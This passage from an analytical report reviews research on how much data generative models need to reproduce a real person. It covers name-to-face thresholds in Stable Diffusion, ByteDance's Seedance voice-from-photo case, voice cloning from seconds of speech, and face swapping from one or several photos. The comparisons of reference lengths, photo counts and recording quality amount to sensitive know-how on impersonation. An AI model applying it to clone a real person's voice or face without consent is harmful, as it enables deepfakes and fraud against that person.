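To test whether people are interchangeable, the team compared pairs of people whose image counts differed by fewer than ten. On average, their scores differed by 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. These averages can hide large differences between individuals, because positive and negative differences cancel out. Most of the pairs also come from the bottom of the range, where dozens of people have almost no pictures and all score near 0. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about people with a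 few hundred pictures, whose scores determine the threshold.

The test for other influences was a real experiment. The team took ten politicians who became prominent after the release of the training data, among them Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on different numbers of pictures of them. To imitate ordinary training, they mixed each politician's pictures with random LAION images, to a total of 10,000, and went through the mixture once. The average similarity rose as follows:

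| Pictures of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The team used a target of 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. The fine-tuned models reached it at 250 pictures. That is close to the 234 the 2024 method gave for the same model, but further from the 284 and 302 the published version gives for two other models in the same series.

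The agreement may also be partly luck. In the experiment, 250 pictures made up 2.5% of the data, while 234 pictures made up about one ten-millionth of the original training set. Adjusting the model more strongly for each picture, or making more passes through the data, would probably have produced a different number. Methods designed for fine-tuning on one person need only a few photos.

The experiment also gives little evidence of a sharp threshold. Similarity rose gradually, and at 100 pictures it was already more than halfway to the bar. Someone with 150 pictures in the training set is harder to draw than someone with 300, but the face doesn't suddenly become recognizable at some number in between.

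To test the assumption that all pictures count equally, the team drew 400 pictures of a politician at random from a larger pool, fine-tuned a model on them, and repeated this 20 times. They report results for five politicians. The scores hardly varied between draws, with standard deviations of 0.02 or 0.03. This shows that one random batch of 400 is about as good as another, but that would be likely even if some pictures were far more useful than others, because every large batch would contain a similar mix. Cobb's 700 group photos are better evidence, and they suggest that the assumption is false.

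The human ratings, the fine-tuning experiment and the comparison between people still support the study's broad finding that these models need something like a few hundred captioned pictures of a person to draw them by name. The evidence falls well short of showing that 364 or 399 is an exact limit.

### Why a low count is no guarantee of privacy

The published paper suggests that a model cannot reproduce someone who falls below the threshold, which could give developers and courts a simple test. This claim is too strong even for the models in the study, given the margin of error and the gradual rise in the fine-tuning experiment. The authors caution that the results depend on the model, its training data, the people sampled, the face recognition network and the algorithm that finds the jump. They also say they cannot predict how the threshold would change for larger models or training sets.

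Newer image generators might need more pictures or fewer. The number needed for celebrities already ranges from 371 to 626 across the four models in the study. A model that learns more from each picture should need fewer, and a model whose developer removed group shots and bad captions might too. The 2025 version of the study added one model to the three from 2024, but the added model was also old. The method requires a training set that outsiders can search, and developers of commercial generators usually keep theirs private.

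Developers could easily measure this threshold for their own models. In the 2024 study, eight graphics processors took 16 hours to generate the pictures for each prompt, so five prompts for one group of 400 people would take a little over three days. A company could publish a threshold with each new model, which would be more useful than an extrapolation from Stable Diffusion.

The exact number matters most to people with 150 or 250 captioned pictures, such as a local councillor or a minor actor, because one model might be able to draw them by name while another might not.

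The question is different for speech, since users of a model like Voicebox can't request a training speaker by name. But a video generator that also produces sound, if trained on videos of people talking, might reproduce someone's voice from just a photo of their face.

### A voice from a photo

In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese video channel Mediastorm, reported on his tests of Seedance 2.0, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance that generates video and sound together. According to CGTN, Pan uploaded a picture of his face, with no recording or text, and the model generated a voice closely matching his own. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that it also recreated his office and showed him from behind, using a single photo. Pan called the results "terrifying", and his video about them drew millions of views.

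Open testing began on a Saturday on Jimeng, ByteDance's video platform in China, and Pan posted his video on the Monday. The same day, TechNode reports, Jimeng's operators announced that they would no longer accept realistic photos or videos of people as references. Jimeng and another ByteDance app, Doubao, also began to require users to record their own face and voice live before creating a digital avatar. Sixth Tone describes the restrictions as temporary and adds that the system also blocked uploads of celebrities' faces.

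A ban on reference photos does not stop anyone from typing a famous name. A week after Pan's video, Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported that ByteDance was rushing to add safeguards against celebrity deepfakes after Disney and Paramount Skydance threatened legal action over copyrighted characters. The news article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the company later made Seedance 2.0 available to paying users of its video editor CapCut in many countries, including the United States.

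Pan's voice could have come from his own videos. He runs a popular channel, so many recordings of his face and voice are public. If ByteDance trained Seedance on them, the model could have learned to connect his face with his voice, much as Stable Diffusion learned to connect names with faces. The office is the best evidence for this, because a man's face doesn't reveal what his office looks like. Unless the photo showed part of the room, the model must have matched it by chance or learned it from footage.

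The model could also have produced a plausible voice based on the picture. A face gives clues to a person's sex, age and build, which are all related to how they sound. A generator adding sound to a picture of a man of Pan's age will produce a voice that suits him, and for a video presenter it might well use the clear standard Mandarin that presenters tend to speak. The result could sound strikingly familiar without containing anything specific to him. The news reports rely on Pan's own judgement of the match and give no similarity scores or tests with other listeners. There is also a selection effect, because a user who uploaded a photo and heard the wrong voice would have had no reason to make a video about it.

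Learning from his videos seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the office, but the evidence is thin. It could also be both, with a rough guess from the face and some details from the videos.

Who is at risk depends on whether the model learned Pan's voice from his videos or guessed it. If it learned the voice, the danger is mostly to people with a lot of public footage, and leaving that footage out of the training set should help. If it guessed, a photo of anyone, including Penhale, would produce a plausible voice, and deleting her data would make no difference. But the guess would often be wrong, and people who know her would probably notice.

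An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would recruit people with many public videos and people with none, matched for age, sex, language and accent, and generate speech from a new photo of each person against a plain background. They would then compare each generated voice with real recordings of that person and of the matched strangers. If the model only guesses from the face, the generated voices in both groups should be about as close to the strangers' voices as to the person's own. If it has learned particular people's voices, the voices generated for people with public videos should be much closer to their own. People whose voices don't suit their faces would be especially informative, because a guess from the face would be wrong.

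ByteDance's announced restrictions make this experiment hard for outsiders to run. Jimeng stopped accepting photos of real people as references. Users who create an avatar of themselves have to record their voice, so a good match would prove nothing. ByteDance could run the experiment with volunteers. It could also check whether the training set included Mediastorm's videos. If it contained neither those videos nor anyone else's footage of Pan, the model must have guessed. If it did include Mediastorm's videos, ByteDance would still need the experiment, or a second model trained without them, to find out whether they caused the match.

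## How much speech a voice clone needs

In 2017, cloning a voice took between 20 minutes and 20 hours of the person's speech. By mid-2018, about five seconds was enough for a recognisable imitation, and since 2023 the usual claim has been that three seconds is enough. Over the same years, the speech used to train the models grew from tens of hours to millions of hours, nearly all of it from people other than the person being cloned.

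The amount of speech needed has fallen less than those figures suggest. In 2018, a clone made from a few seconds of speech only loosely resembled the person, and with some current systems the likeness still improves with samples of up to 20 or 30 seconds. Copying how someone talks, as well as the sound of their voice, takes minutes of speech.

### From 20 hours to three seconds

The first neural speech systems could each speak in only one voice. Such a model could need about 20 hours of recordings, according to *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Deep Voice 2, a 2017 model, reduced this to about 20 minutes per person by learning 108 voices together. The voices shared most of the model, and only a short list of numbers was specific to each. The model could speak only in those 108 voices, so keeping someone's recordings out of the training set would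 have been enough to stop it from imitating them.

In February 2018, Arık and colleagues showed how to remove that limit. They trained a model on 820 hours of speech from 2,484 people, then cloned the voices of 108 others in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on clips of the new person. The other was to use a second network, a speaker encoder, to turn the clips into an embedding that the speech model takes as input. Listeners rated the likeness on a scale up to 4. Real recordings of the same person averaged 3.91, and recordings of different people averaged 1.52. With a single clip of perhaps three seconds, both kinds of clone scored about 2.5, less than halfway between those two averages. With ten clips, fine-tuning reached 3.16 and the encoder 2.85.

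A few months later, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, trained the speaker encoder separately to tell whether two clips come from the same person. That task needs no transcripts and tolerates background noise, so the Google team could use 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 people, or roughly 39,000 hours at a typical length of 3.9 seconds. The part that produces speech trained on far less, 436 hours of audiobooks in the larger version. From about five seconds of a new speaker, this version made clones that scored 3.03 out of 5 for likeness, compared with 4.33 for two real recordings of one person and 1.83 for recordings of two people of the same sex.

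*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system that clones a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft trained it on 60,000 hours of audiobooks by more than 7,000 readers, while earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. Listeners scored its clones 0.93 points higher for likeness than those of the best previous system. *VALL-E 2* (2024) claimed human parity for a successor to VALL-E that Microsoft trained on 50,000 hours from about the same number of readers, so that improvement did not come from more data.

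Other developers have kept the three-second sample and trained on more data. In its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team advertises models that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. They were trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, or about 570 years of continuous talking. The models are open-weight, and the licence allows almost any use.

| Date | System | Speech from the target | Speech from other people |
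|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Single-voice models | 20 hours | None |
| 2017 | Deep Voice 2 | 20 minutes | About 36 hours, 107 people |
| February 2018 | Arık and colleagues | One to ten short clips | 820 hours, 2,484 people |
| June 2018 | Jia and colleagues | 5 seconds | 436 hours with transcripts, 1,172 people; about 39,000 hours without, 18,000 people |
| January 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours, over 7,000 people |
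| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds | Over 5 million hours |

The amount of speech needed to clone a voice has hardly changed since 2018. Jia and colleagues used references of about five seconds in their main tests, but three seconds worked just as well when they varied the length. VALL-E's three seconds was therefore a smaller step than it looks, though the quality of clones made from so little speech has improved. The figure in a paper's abstract is the length its developers chose to test, which may not be the shortest that works.

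Training data has grown, but the comparison between VALL-E and systems that used "at most 600 hours" seems to leave out recordings used only to train speaker encoders. If those are included, Google's 2018 system had already used about two thirds as much speech as VALL-E.

### Why other people's speech helps

A person says about eight words in three seconds. Those words contain only some of the sounds of the language, all in one tone of voice. A clone has to be able to say anything, so the missing information comes from the training set.

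A model trained on thousands of speakers has learned how voices vary in pitch, how accents change particular vowels, and which features tend to go together. To clone a new voice, it only has to find where that voice fits within the variation it has already learned, which takes far less data than learning the variation itself. Because features tend to go together, the model can estimate many of them from a few.

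A speaker encoder represents a voice as an embedding, which is a position in a space of possible voices. Jia and colleagues demonstrated this by giving their model ten random embeddings instead of embeddings computed from reference recordings. The model produced ten natural-sounding voices that belonged to nobody. Even the closest training speakers had similarity scores of only about 0.2 with these voices.

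VALL-E works by continuing the reference. A codec, a program that converts audio into a sequence of codes and back, encodes the reference. Given these codes and the new text, the model predicts the codes that should follow. It keeps the same voice for the same reason Voicebox does when it fills a gap.

An embedding is compact but loses detail, whereas continuation keeps more of the speaker's delivery, along with any faults in the recording. Qwen3-TTS offers both. MiniMax compared the two methods on its own system in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025). For English speakers, clones made from an embedding alone had a similarity score of 0.692. Also giving the model the reference recording and its transcript to continue raised the score to 0.738, slightly above the 0.730 for two real recordings of one person, but increased the word error rate from 1.65% to 1.90%.

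The results of Jia and colleagues suggest that the number of other speakers in the training data matters a great deal. When they increased the number of people in the encoder's training data from about 1,200 to 18,000, the clones' likeness score rose from 2.23 to 3.03. The number of speakers was not the only difference, because the largest collection came from a different source and the smallest ones trained a smaller network. In a version whose speech-producing part had trained on only 98 people, clones of audiobook readers scored 1.82, no better than a random person of the same sex.

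Being in the training set also made less difference as the set grew. In the version with 98 training speakers, clones of those speakers scored 4.22 and clones of new speakers 3.28. With about 1,200 training speakers, the scores were 3.28 and 3.03. In the Voicebox experiment, with some 7,000 speakers, leaving people out of the training set barely changed their clones. The gaps in the 2018 scores are approximate because the groups contained different people, but they fit the idea that each speaker adds less as a model covers more voices. If ten hours of Penhale's speech had been in Qwen3-TTS's training data, they would have made up at most one part in 500,000 of it.

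Models do worse on voices unlike those they were trained on. Google trained its encoder only on speakers with North American accents, and listeners noticed that clones of British speakers sometimes had the wrong accent. If Penhale has a strong Cornish accent, a model trained on few Cornish speakers would probably lose some of it.

Cloning may not require millions of hours of speech. *MambaVoiceCloning* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 269 hours of audiobooks from about 1,150 readers, and listeners rated the model's clones of English speakers who were not in the training data at about 4 out of 5 for likeness. Those speakers were reading clean, scripted sentences. The largest collections probably matter more for other languages, unusual voices and emotional speech.

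### What a longer reference adds

Several teams have measured how a clone improves as the reference recording gets longer, with the model otherwise unchanged. Two of the most informative tests date from November 2026. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cut recordings of 30 English speakers to four lengths and had its model say the same four sentences each time. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) tested a Turkish cloning system on four speakers.

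| Study | How it measured likeness | Result by length of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 1 s: 2.85; 2 s: 3.17; 3 s: 3.31; 5 s: 3.28; 10 s: 3.18 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 |
| Ma and colleagues | Similarity score | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 |
| Saygili and colleagues | Similarity score | 5 s: 0.56; 20 to 30 s: 0.64 to 0.67 |

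The scores are comparable only within a row.

The 2018 system stopped improving at about three seconds of reference speech, as judged by listeners. A recognition network, which might detect differences that listeners miss, showed the same pattern. Its error rate at matching clones to the right person fell from 17.3% with one second of speech to 10.8% with three, and was 11.5% with ten. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the embedding, which has no room for the extra detail a longer recording could add.

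In Kumar and colleagues' results, the ratings level off between six and eight seconds of reference speech. They rise by only 0.16 points from two seconds to eight, and each rating has a margin of error of about 0.1, so even a two-second reference may be nearly as good as an eight-second one.

The model that Ma and colleagues tested condenses the reference recording into eight lists of numbers, each three times as long as Google's single embedding. The similarity score between clone and speaker rose by 0.05 to 0.07 each time the reference doubled in length, and had not clearly levelled off at 24 seconds. Lengthening the reference from three seconds to 12 improved the clones of 28 of the 30 speakers. The team compared each clone with a separate recording of the person, so copying the quirks of the reference did not raise the score.

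This test probably understates the value of a longer recording. The model also takes a conventional speaker embedding as input, and the team computed it from the full 24 seconds every time, so that only the eight lists would vary. Someone with only a three-second clip would not have that embedding, so their clone would presumably score below 0.378.

A longer reference can also make a clone worse. In the Turkish system, about half of the characters in the output were wrong with a 60-second reference, and 90% were wrong with a two-minute one. A likely reason is that the model had not been trained on references that long, although the team did not test this.

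Two or three seconds of speech are enough to reproduce a speaker's apparent sex, pitch range and general sound. After that, the benefit of a longer recording depends mainly on the system. In every row of the table, the fastest gains come before eleven seconds, the length of Penhale's voicemail greeting. In the test with the largest gains, doubling a recording of about that length added only 0.05.

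### What minutes add

The timbre of a voice, its sound quality, changes little from one sentence to the next. Prosody (rhythm, pauses, emphasis and intonation) varies with mood and situation, and a few seconds of speech give only one example of it.

Clones tend to copy that example. Ma and colleagues gave their model reference recordings of the same people reading quickly, slowly or in a high voice. The new speech was 7% shorter after fast references and 13% longer after slow ones, and high-pitched references raised its pitch by about six semitones. A clone made from Penhale's greeting would probably say everything the way she spoke in the greeting.

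In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether much longer reference recordings could capture someone's habits of speech. They added a component to Qwen3-TTS that condenses up to 30 minutes of recordings, and tested it on 37 Chinese and English speakers. Similarity of timbre stayed about the same as the recordings lengthened from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Most measures of prosody improved unevenly up to around ten minutes, then stopped improving.

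The lack of improvement in timbre is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original speaker encoder still supplied the timbre and the new component dealt only with prosody.

The gains in prosody were modest. In Chinese, the average error in speaking speed fell from about 17% for the ordinary model with a ten-second reference to about 15% for the new model with a ten-minute one. Listeners rated how closely the prosody matched a real recording of the same sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rose from 2.94 to 3.53 in Chinese and from 3.13 to 3.53 in English. Only part of that rise came from the longer reference, because the new model had also had an extra round of training based on one very expressive speaker. Before that round, it scored 3.24 in Chinese and 3.20 in English with the same ten minutes.

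Fine-tuning is another way to use minutes of speech. It can adjust millions of parameters, which can hold more detail than a single embedding. The operators of the Turkish system fine-tune it on one to five minutes of a person's speech, which takes about two minutes of computing. For four speakers, this raised the average similarity score from 0.651 with a good 20-second reference to 0.770, a bigger gain than the same system got from using longer references.

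More recordings did not always help. One speaker's clone scored 0.72 after fine-tuning on 78 seconds of speech and 0.68 after fine-tuning on 580 seconds. Saygili and colleagues suspect that whether the training and test recordings come from the same session matters more than the amount of audio. They also warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, and the difference here is 0.04.

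Ten minutes of reference audio may even work as well as fine-tuning on much longer recordings. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-TTS for each of their 37 speakers, using an average of about 1.7 hours of recordings per person. Listeners rated the prosody of these copies at 3.47 in Chinese and 3.27 in English, slightly lower than they rated the model that used ten minutes of reference audio.

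Ten minutes of Teller's speech is easy to find because decades of his film dialogue are online, but much of it is acting, so a clone might pick up his characters' habits. Penhale has eleven seconds of speech online, but a colleague who recorded one long meeting with her would have enough.

### How recording quality matters

Background noise can do more damage than a short reference. In the Turkish system, noise 12 decibels quieter than the speech, clearly audible but not loud enough to drown out the words, made the model skip 29% to 49% of the words it was supposed to say. Using the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20 raised the similarity score from 0.637 to 0.672, another difference below the team's own threshold.

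Continuation, in which the model continues the reference recording, was especially prone to errors. The operators of the Turkish system first used it for all their clones, and customers complained of missing words, gaps and loops. In a test that included poor recordings, the model skipped 21.9% of words. When the operators stopped using continuation and added automatic checks, the figure fell to 1.7%, with no loss of likeness on clean recordings.

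Large amounts of speech do not make up for unsuitable recordings. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) fine-tuned a small speech model on each of six audiobook readers. The likeness improved for all six, but sound quality, which was scored automatically, improved only for the three readers with less than four hours of recordings each. Among the three with 14 to 18 hours, it fell for two and stayed the same for one. Purwar and Choudhary's explanation is that recordings which all sound alike teach the model their noise and artefacts along with the voice. The evidence for this is mixed, because the reader whose recordings varied least in loudness was the one whose score did not change. The two groups also came from different collections, which alone could explain the result.

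The kind of speech matters too. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning systems on read sentences, meetings, emotional speech and air traffic control radio. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. Qwen3-TTS was the best at producing intelligible speech in the right pitch range but trailed on prosody. The automatic measures ranked the systems differently than human listeners did.

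Most claims that a voice can be cloned from three seconds of speech are based on clean recordings of people reading aloud, so they may not hold for a clip from a noisy phone call. Eleven seconds of Penhale speaking clearly into her phone may well produce a better clone than an hour of her talking in a crowded pub.

### A video generator that gained voice cloning

Voice cloning no longer requires a model designed for it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Russian laboratory added it to a general video generator in August 2026. The generator, part of the Kandinsky series, could already produce video with speech from a written description, but users could not control whose voice it used.

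The team supplied the reference both as an embedding and as a recording for the model to continue. The model could process the recording without new parts, but the team added one layer for the embedding. They set all of that layer's parameters to zero so that the model initially behaved exactly as before, then fine-tuned the whole model for a comparatively short time.

The new layer is only a small part of what made this possible. Fine-tuning also changed the rest of the model, and the embeddings came from the speaker encoder the Qwen team released with Qwen3-TTS. The generator had already learned to produce speech by training on a large private collection of videos.

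The team tested the new model on 674 sentences in the voices of 30 English speakers. When they compared each clone with its reference clip, the new model had higher similarity scores than five other cloning models, including two versions of Qwen3-TTS, on all three recognition networks they used. Its average lead over the smaller Qwen3-TTS was 0.041. The lead shrank to about 0.026 when the team compared the clones with an average of four recordings of the person, so some of it came from copying the quirks of one clip. The new model also had a higher word error rate, at 5.8% against 0.8% for the smaller Qwen3-TTS. People in the study rated only speech generated without a reference, so it is unknown whether people would find these clones more convincing.

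The likeness improved with references of up to four seconds and then levelled off. The model was trained on references of at most four seconds, so it may never have learned to use longer ones. Below two seconds, one of the recognition networks gave much lower scores. Recording quality mattered, as it did with the Turkish system. Removing noise from amateur recordings helped, but the same processing slightly harmed clean studio recordings.

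This weakens one possible safeguard, releasing video generators without a way to supply a reference voice, because someone else could try to add that ability to an open-weight generator. Outsiders might find this harder than the Kandinsky team did, since the team worked on its own model with its own data. They may not need to try, because NAVA, a downloadable audio-video generator included in the comparison, already accepts a reference voice. Its clones were a weaker match than Qwen3-TTS's on all three networks.

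## How many photos a face clone needs

In 2017, putting someone's face into a video took hundreds of pictures of that person and hours of training. By 2022, an image generator could learn a new subject from three to five photos. Current image and video models can work from a single photo, with no training on the person.

One clear photo now provides most of the likeness that recognition networks can measure. Further photos mainly add details missing from the first, such as a gap between the front teeth, which the model would otherwise fill in with something plausible.

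### Face swaps trained on one person

The original deepfake method dates from 2017, according to *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022). *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how a popular open-source version works. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. To put Teller's face on a stunt double, a studio would train one encoder on frames of both men and a separate decoder for each man. Because both decoders work from the same code, it comes to hold mainly what the two sets of pictures share, such as head angle or smile width, and each decoder supplies its own man's face. The studio would then encode a frame of the double and pass the code to Teller's decoder, which would produce Teller's face with the double's smile.

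Nearly everything that Teller's decoder learns about faces comes from pictures of Teller, so it needs a lot of them. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, used a related method to train face swaps for 16 pairs of people. They used about 200 video frames of each person for faces 64 pixels wide and about 400 for faces 128 pixels wide. Both sets came from roughly 50 seconds of video, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the requirement was smaller than these counts suggest. The task was also fairly easy because the researchers paired people who already looked alike.

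A face clone needs fewer images if they are varied photos rather than video frames. In *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Korshunova, Shi and colleagues (2016) put Nicolas Cage's face on other people using about 60 photos of him from the internet. Their network also learned from 200,000 pictures of other celebrities, but each new target required a new network. The results looked less like Cage in profile than from the front, possibly because few of the photos showed him in profile. The swapped faces also kept the original person's head shape.

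A model already trained on other people's faces can need fewer photos of the person being cloned. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022), a project to hide patients' identities in videos, started each DeepFaceLab swap from a model trained on 100,000 face images of six people. *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) used a model trained on a large collection of videos of people talking, with some parameters shared across everyone and others specific to each person. A second network predicts the person-specific parameters from as little as one frame, whereas comparable earlier systems needed several minutes of video.

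Even before that, a single photo was enough for a basic face swap. *FSNet* (2018) describes a method that was trained on a large set of other faces and needed no further training on the person being swapped. As with speech, the minimum amount of data needed fell early, and much of the later progress was in quality.

### Fine-tuning and reference photos

*DreamBooth* (2022) introduced a way to add a subject to a general image generator using three to five pictures of it. The user pairs the pictures with an invented word and trains the model until the word produces that subject. The model can already draw people, objects and lighting, so to clone a face it only has to learn which person the word refers to.

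A model fine-tuned on so few pictures may learn to draw one person and forget the general concept of a person, as *The Big Data Myth* (2023) explains. A model fine-tuned on Penhale, for example, might draw her whenever someone asks for a woman. DreamBooth adds a term to the training loss that preserves the general concept.

DreamBooth demonstrated its method mainly on animals and objects, so three to five photos is not a measured minimum for human faces. People notice small errors in a face they know that they would overlook in a picture of a dog.

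*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes two lighter alternatives. Textual Inversion, also from 2022, leaves the model unchanged and learns only a list of numbers that represents the new subject in a prompt. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters, which users can save as a separate file and share online.

IP-Adapter (2023) and its successors InstantID and PuLID (both 2024) removed the need to train a model on each person. They add a component to an already trained image generator that converts a reference photo into numbers, which the generator uses alongside the prompt. Developers train the component once, on pictures of many people, and it then works for people who weren't in those pictures. General image models such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 now accept reference photos directly, without an added component.

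| Year | Method | Pictures of the person | Training on that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Korshunova and colleagues | About 60 photos | Hours |
| 2018 | Korshunov and Marcel | 200 to 400 video frames | 4 to 12 hours |
| 2018 | *FSNet* | 1 photo | None |
| 2019 | Zakharov and colleagues | 1 to 32 video frames | None, or a few minutes |
| 2022 | *DreamBooth* | 3 to 5 photos | Fine-tuning |
| 2023–24 | IP-Adapter, InstantID, PuLID | 1 photo | None |

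### What more photos add

The most careful comparison of one photo with many is *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, November 2026), a study by university and Netflix researchers that tested face-swapping systems on 240 people. Each system received either one or 24 photos of a person and put that person's face into a picture of someone else. The team used the face recognition network ArcFace to score the results against 24 other photos of the person that no system had received, so a system could not raise its score by copying a photo it had been given.

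| | 1 photo | 24 photos |
|---|---|---|
| MYSTIQUE | 0.467 | 0.601 |
| InSwapper | 0.606 | 0.715 |
| Face-Adapter | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| SimSwap | 0.414 | 0.500 |

On the same scale, a real photo of the person scores 0.677 and a photo of someone else scores 0.011. With one photo, these four systems scored 78% to 85% as high as they did with 24. With five photos, InSwapper scored higher than a real photo, so well over half of its gain came from the first four photos added.

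When a fake scores higher than a real photo, that is a reason to distrust the score. InSwapper builds its faces from the output of a recognition network very similar to ArcFace, and this probably inflates its score. People who were shown three photos of the target chose MYSTIQUE's picture over InSwapper's as the better likeness in 98% of trials. But they may have been responding partly to picture quality, because across the study they also judged the better likeness to be the more realistic picture 87% of the time. The team did not ask people to compare clones made from one photo with clones made from 24, so it is unclear how visible that difference is.

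Small features show the benefit of extra photos more clearly. For three people, Cheng and colleagues ordered the photos so that the first one hid a distinctive detail and the next two showed it. With three photos, MYSTIQUE reproduced one person's mole and another's gap between the front teeth, but it needed 24 to reproduce the third person's dimples. InSwapper never reproduced the mole or the gap, yet it had the higher ArcFace score in all three cases. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a clone can score well without details that a friend would look for.

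Extra photos also help a model ignore things that don't belong to the person. From a single photo, MYSTIQUE copied one person's glasses and another's fringe into the result, and treated black-and-white film as part of someone's appearance. Adding two more photos without these features removed them.

Face shape improved less with more photos. The team tested this on 29 computer-generated characters, whose true appearance in each scene they could render. Leaving the original person's jawline in place would have produced an average error of 0.128. MYSTIQUE's jawlines had an average error of 0.090 with one picture of the character and 0.083 with 24, so the first picture provided most of the improvement.

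Zakharov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on talking heads in 2019. They showed people three images of the same person, one of them generated, and asked which was fake. When the model was fine-tuned on one frame, people were right 46% of the time. This fell to 39% with eight frames and 33% with 32, the rate expected from guessing. The ArcFace score rose from 0.35 to 0.42 and then 0.45. All the frames of a person came from one video, so the test did not measure how well the model would handle a new haircut or different lighting.

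Penhale's three online photos could therefore produce a noticeably better clone than one would, if they show different things. Three pictures of her facing the camera with her mouth closed would add little. Someone with 24 varied holiday photos of her would have about as much material as any of these tests used, and Teller's 40,000 photos would probably produce only a slightly better clone.

### Pose, expression, light and age

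A face is harder to clone when shown from an unusual angle, though angle matters less than it did in 2016. With 24 photos of each person, MYSTIQUE's ArcFace score was 0.57 when the new picture showed the face from the front with various emotions, and 0.53 when the camera angle varied. The test used only four people's faces, each combined with four poses or scene subjects, so the difference may not be reliable.

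Fitting a face into a scene can make it look less like the person. Cheng and colleagues could adjust how strongly MYSTIQUE followed the expression and lighting of the original picture. Tripling the expression setting lowered the ArcFace score from 0.601 to 0.544, and tripling the lighting setting lowered it to 0.509.

Resemblance between the two people in a swap made little difference. The average score was 0.609 when they matched in sex and ethnicity and were close in age, and 0.601 when they were at least 30 years apart. Swaps between a man and a woman scored slightly worse, at 0.587.

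A face clone looks about as old as the person was in the photos. For four people, the team combined photos from when they were younger with photos taken decades later, and could move the face gradually from one age to the other. A user could choose any point in Teller's twenty-year career, while a clone of Penhale would look as old as she does in her photos.

### Differences between groups of people

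MYSTIQUE makes people's skin too light, especially dark skin. On a standard measure of skin colour, its results were 21 degrees lighter than the real person for the darkest-skinned third of people and 7 degrees lighter for the lightest-skinned third. Three other systems, including InSwapper, stayed much closer to the skin brightness of the original picture, so the error is avoidable.

A model's general knowledge of faces may also be less detailed for some groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) used image generators to invent people. With one generator, Z-Image-Turbo, 70% of the West African faces were near-duplicates of one another, compared with 26% of the Northern European faces. These faces were not clones, but if a model has learned a narrower range of West African faces, it will presumably have less to draw on when it fills in what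 a photo of a West African person doesn't show.

The bias also affects the scores. Recognition networks give pairs of strangers from some groups higher similarity scores than pairs from others, whether the faces are real or invented. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of a good clone for someone in a higher-scoring group.

### General image models in 2026

Ren and colleagues tested how well general image models preserve a face, using images of about 300 people and scoring the results with an ArcFace network from the InsightFace project. When given one reference photo and asked to put the person in a new scene, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.64 on average and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.50.

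The likeness was weaker for small faces. When the face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.56 and NB2 0.49, compared with about 0.7 for both with larger faces. Errors also accumulated over repeated edits, because each edit started from the slightly wrong face the previous one had produced. After four edits, GPT-Image-2's score had fallen from 0.71 to 0.53 and NB2's from 0.65 to 0.50.

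Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a product that builds a reusable profile of a person from a set of photos. Adding the profile raised GPT-Image-2's score for new scenes to 0.78 and NB2's to 0.75. People who knew the subjects also preferred the pictures made with a profile, so some of the gain is real. But the comparison favours the product, because it had more photos and because the team scored every picture against the average embedding of the same photos used to build the profile.

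Using an average embedding raises everyone's scores. If the embeddings all have length 1, the similarity to their average equals the mean of the separate similarities divided by the average's length, and that length is less than 1 unless the photos are identical. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, real photos of one person have a similarity of about 0.68, so the average of 24 embeddings would have a length of about 0.83. A picture that scored 0.50 in that study would score about 0.60 by the method of Ren and colleagues.

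This partly explains why general models look much worse in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, where a GPT image model scored 0.414 with eight photos and a Gemini model scored 0.371 with one. Those tests also used different models and a different task.

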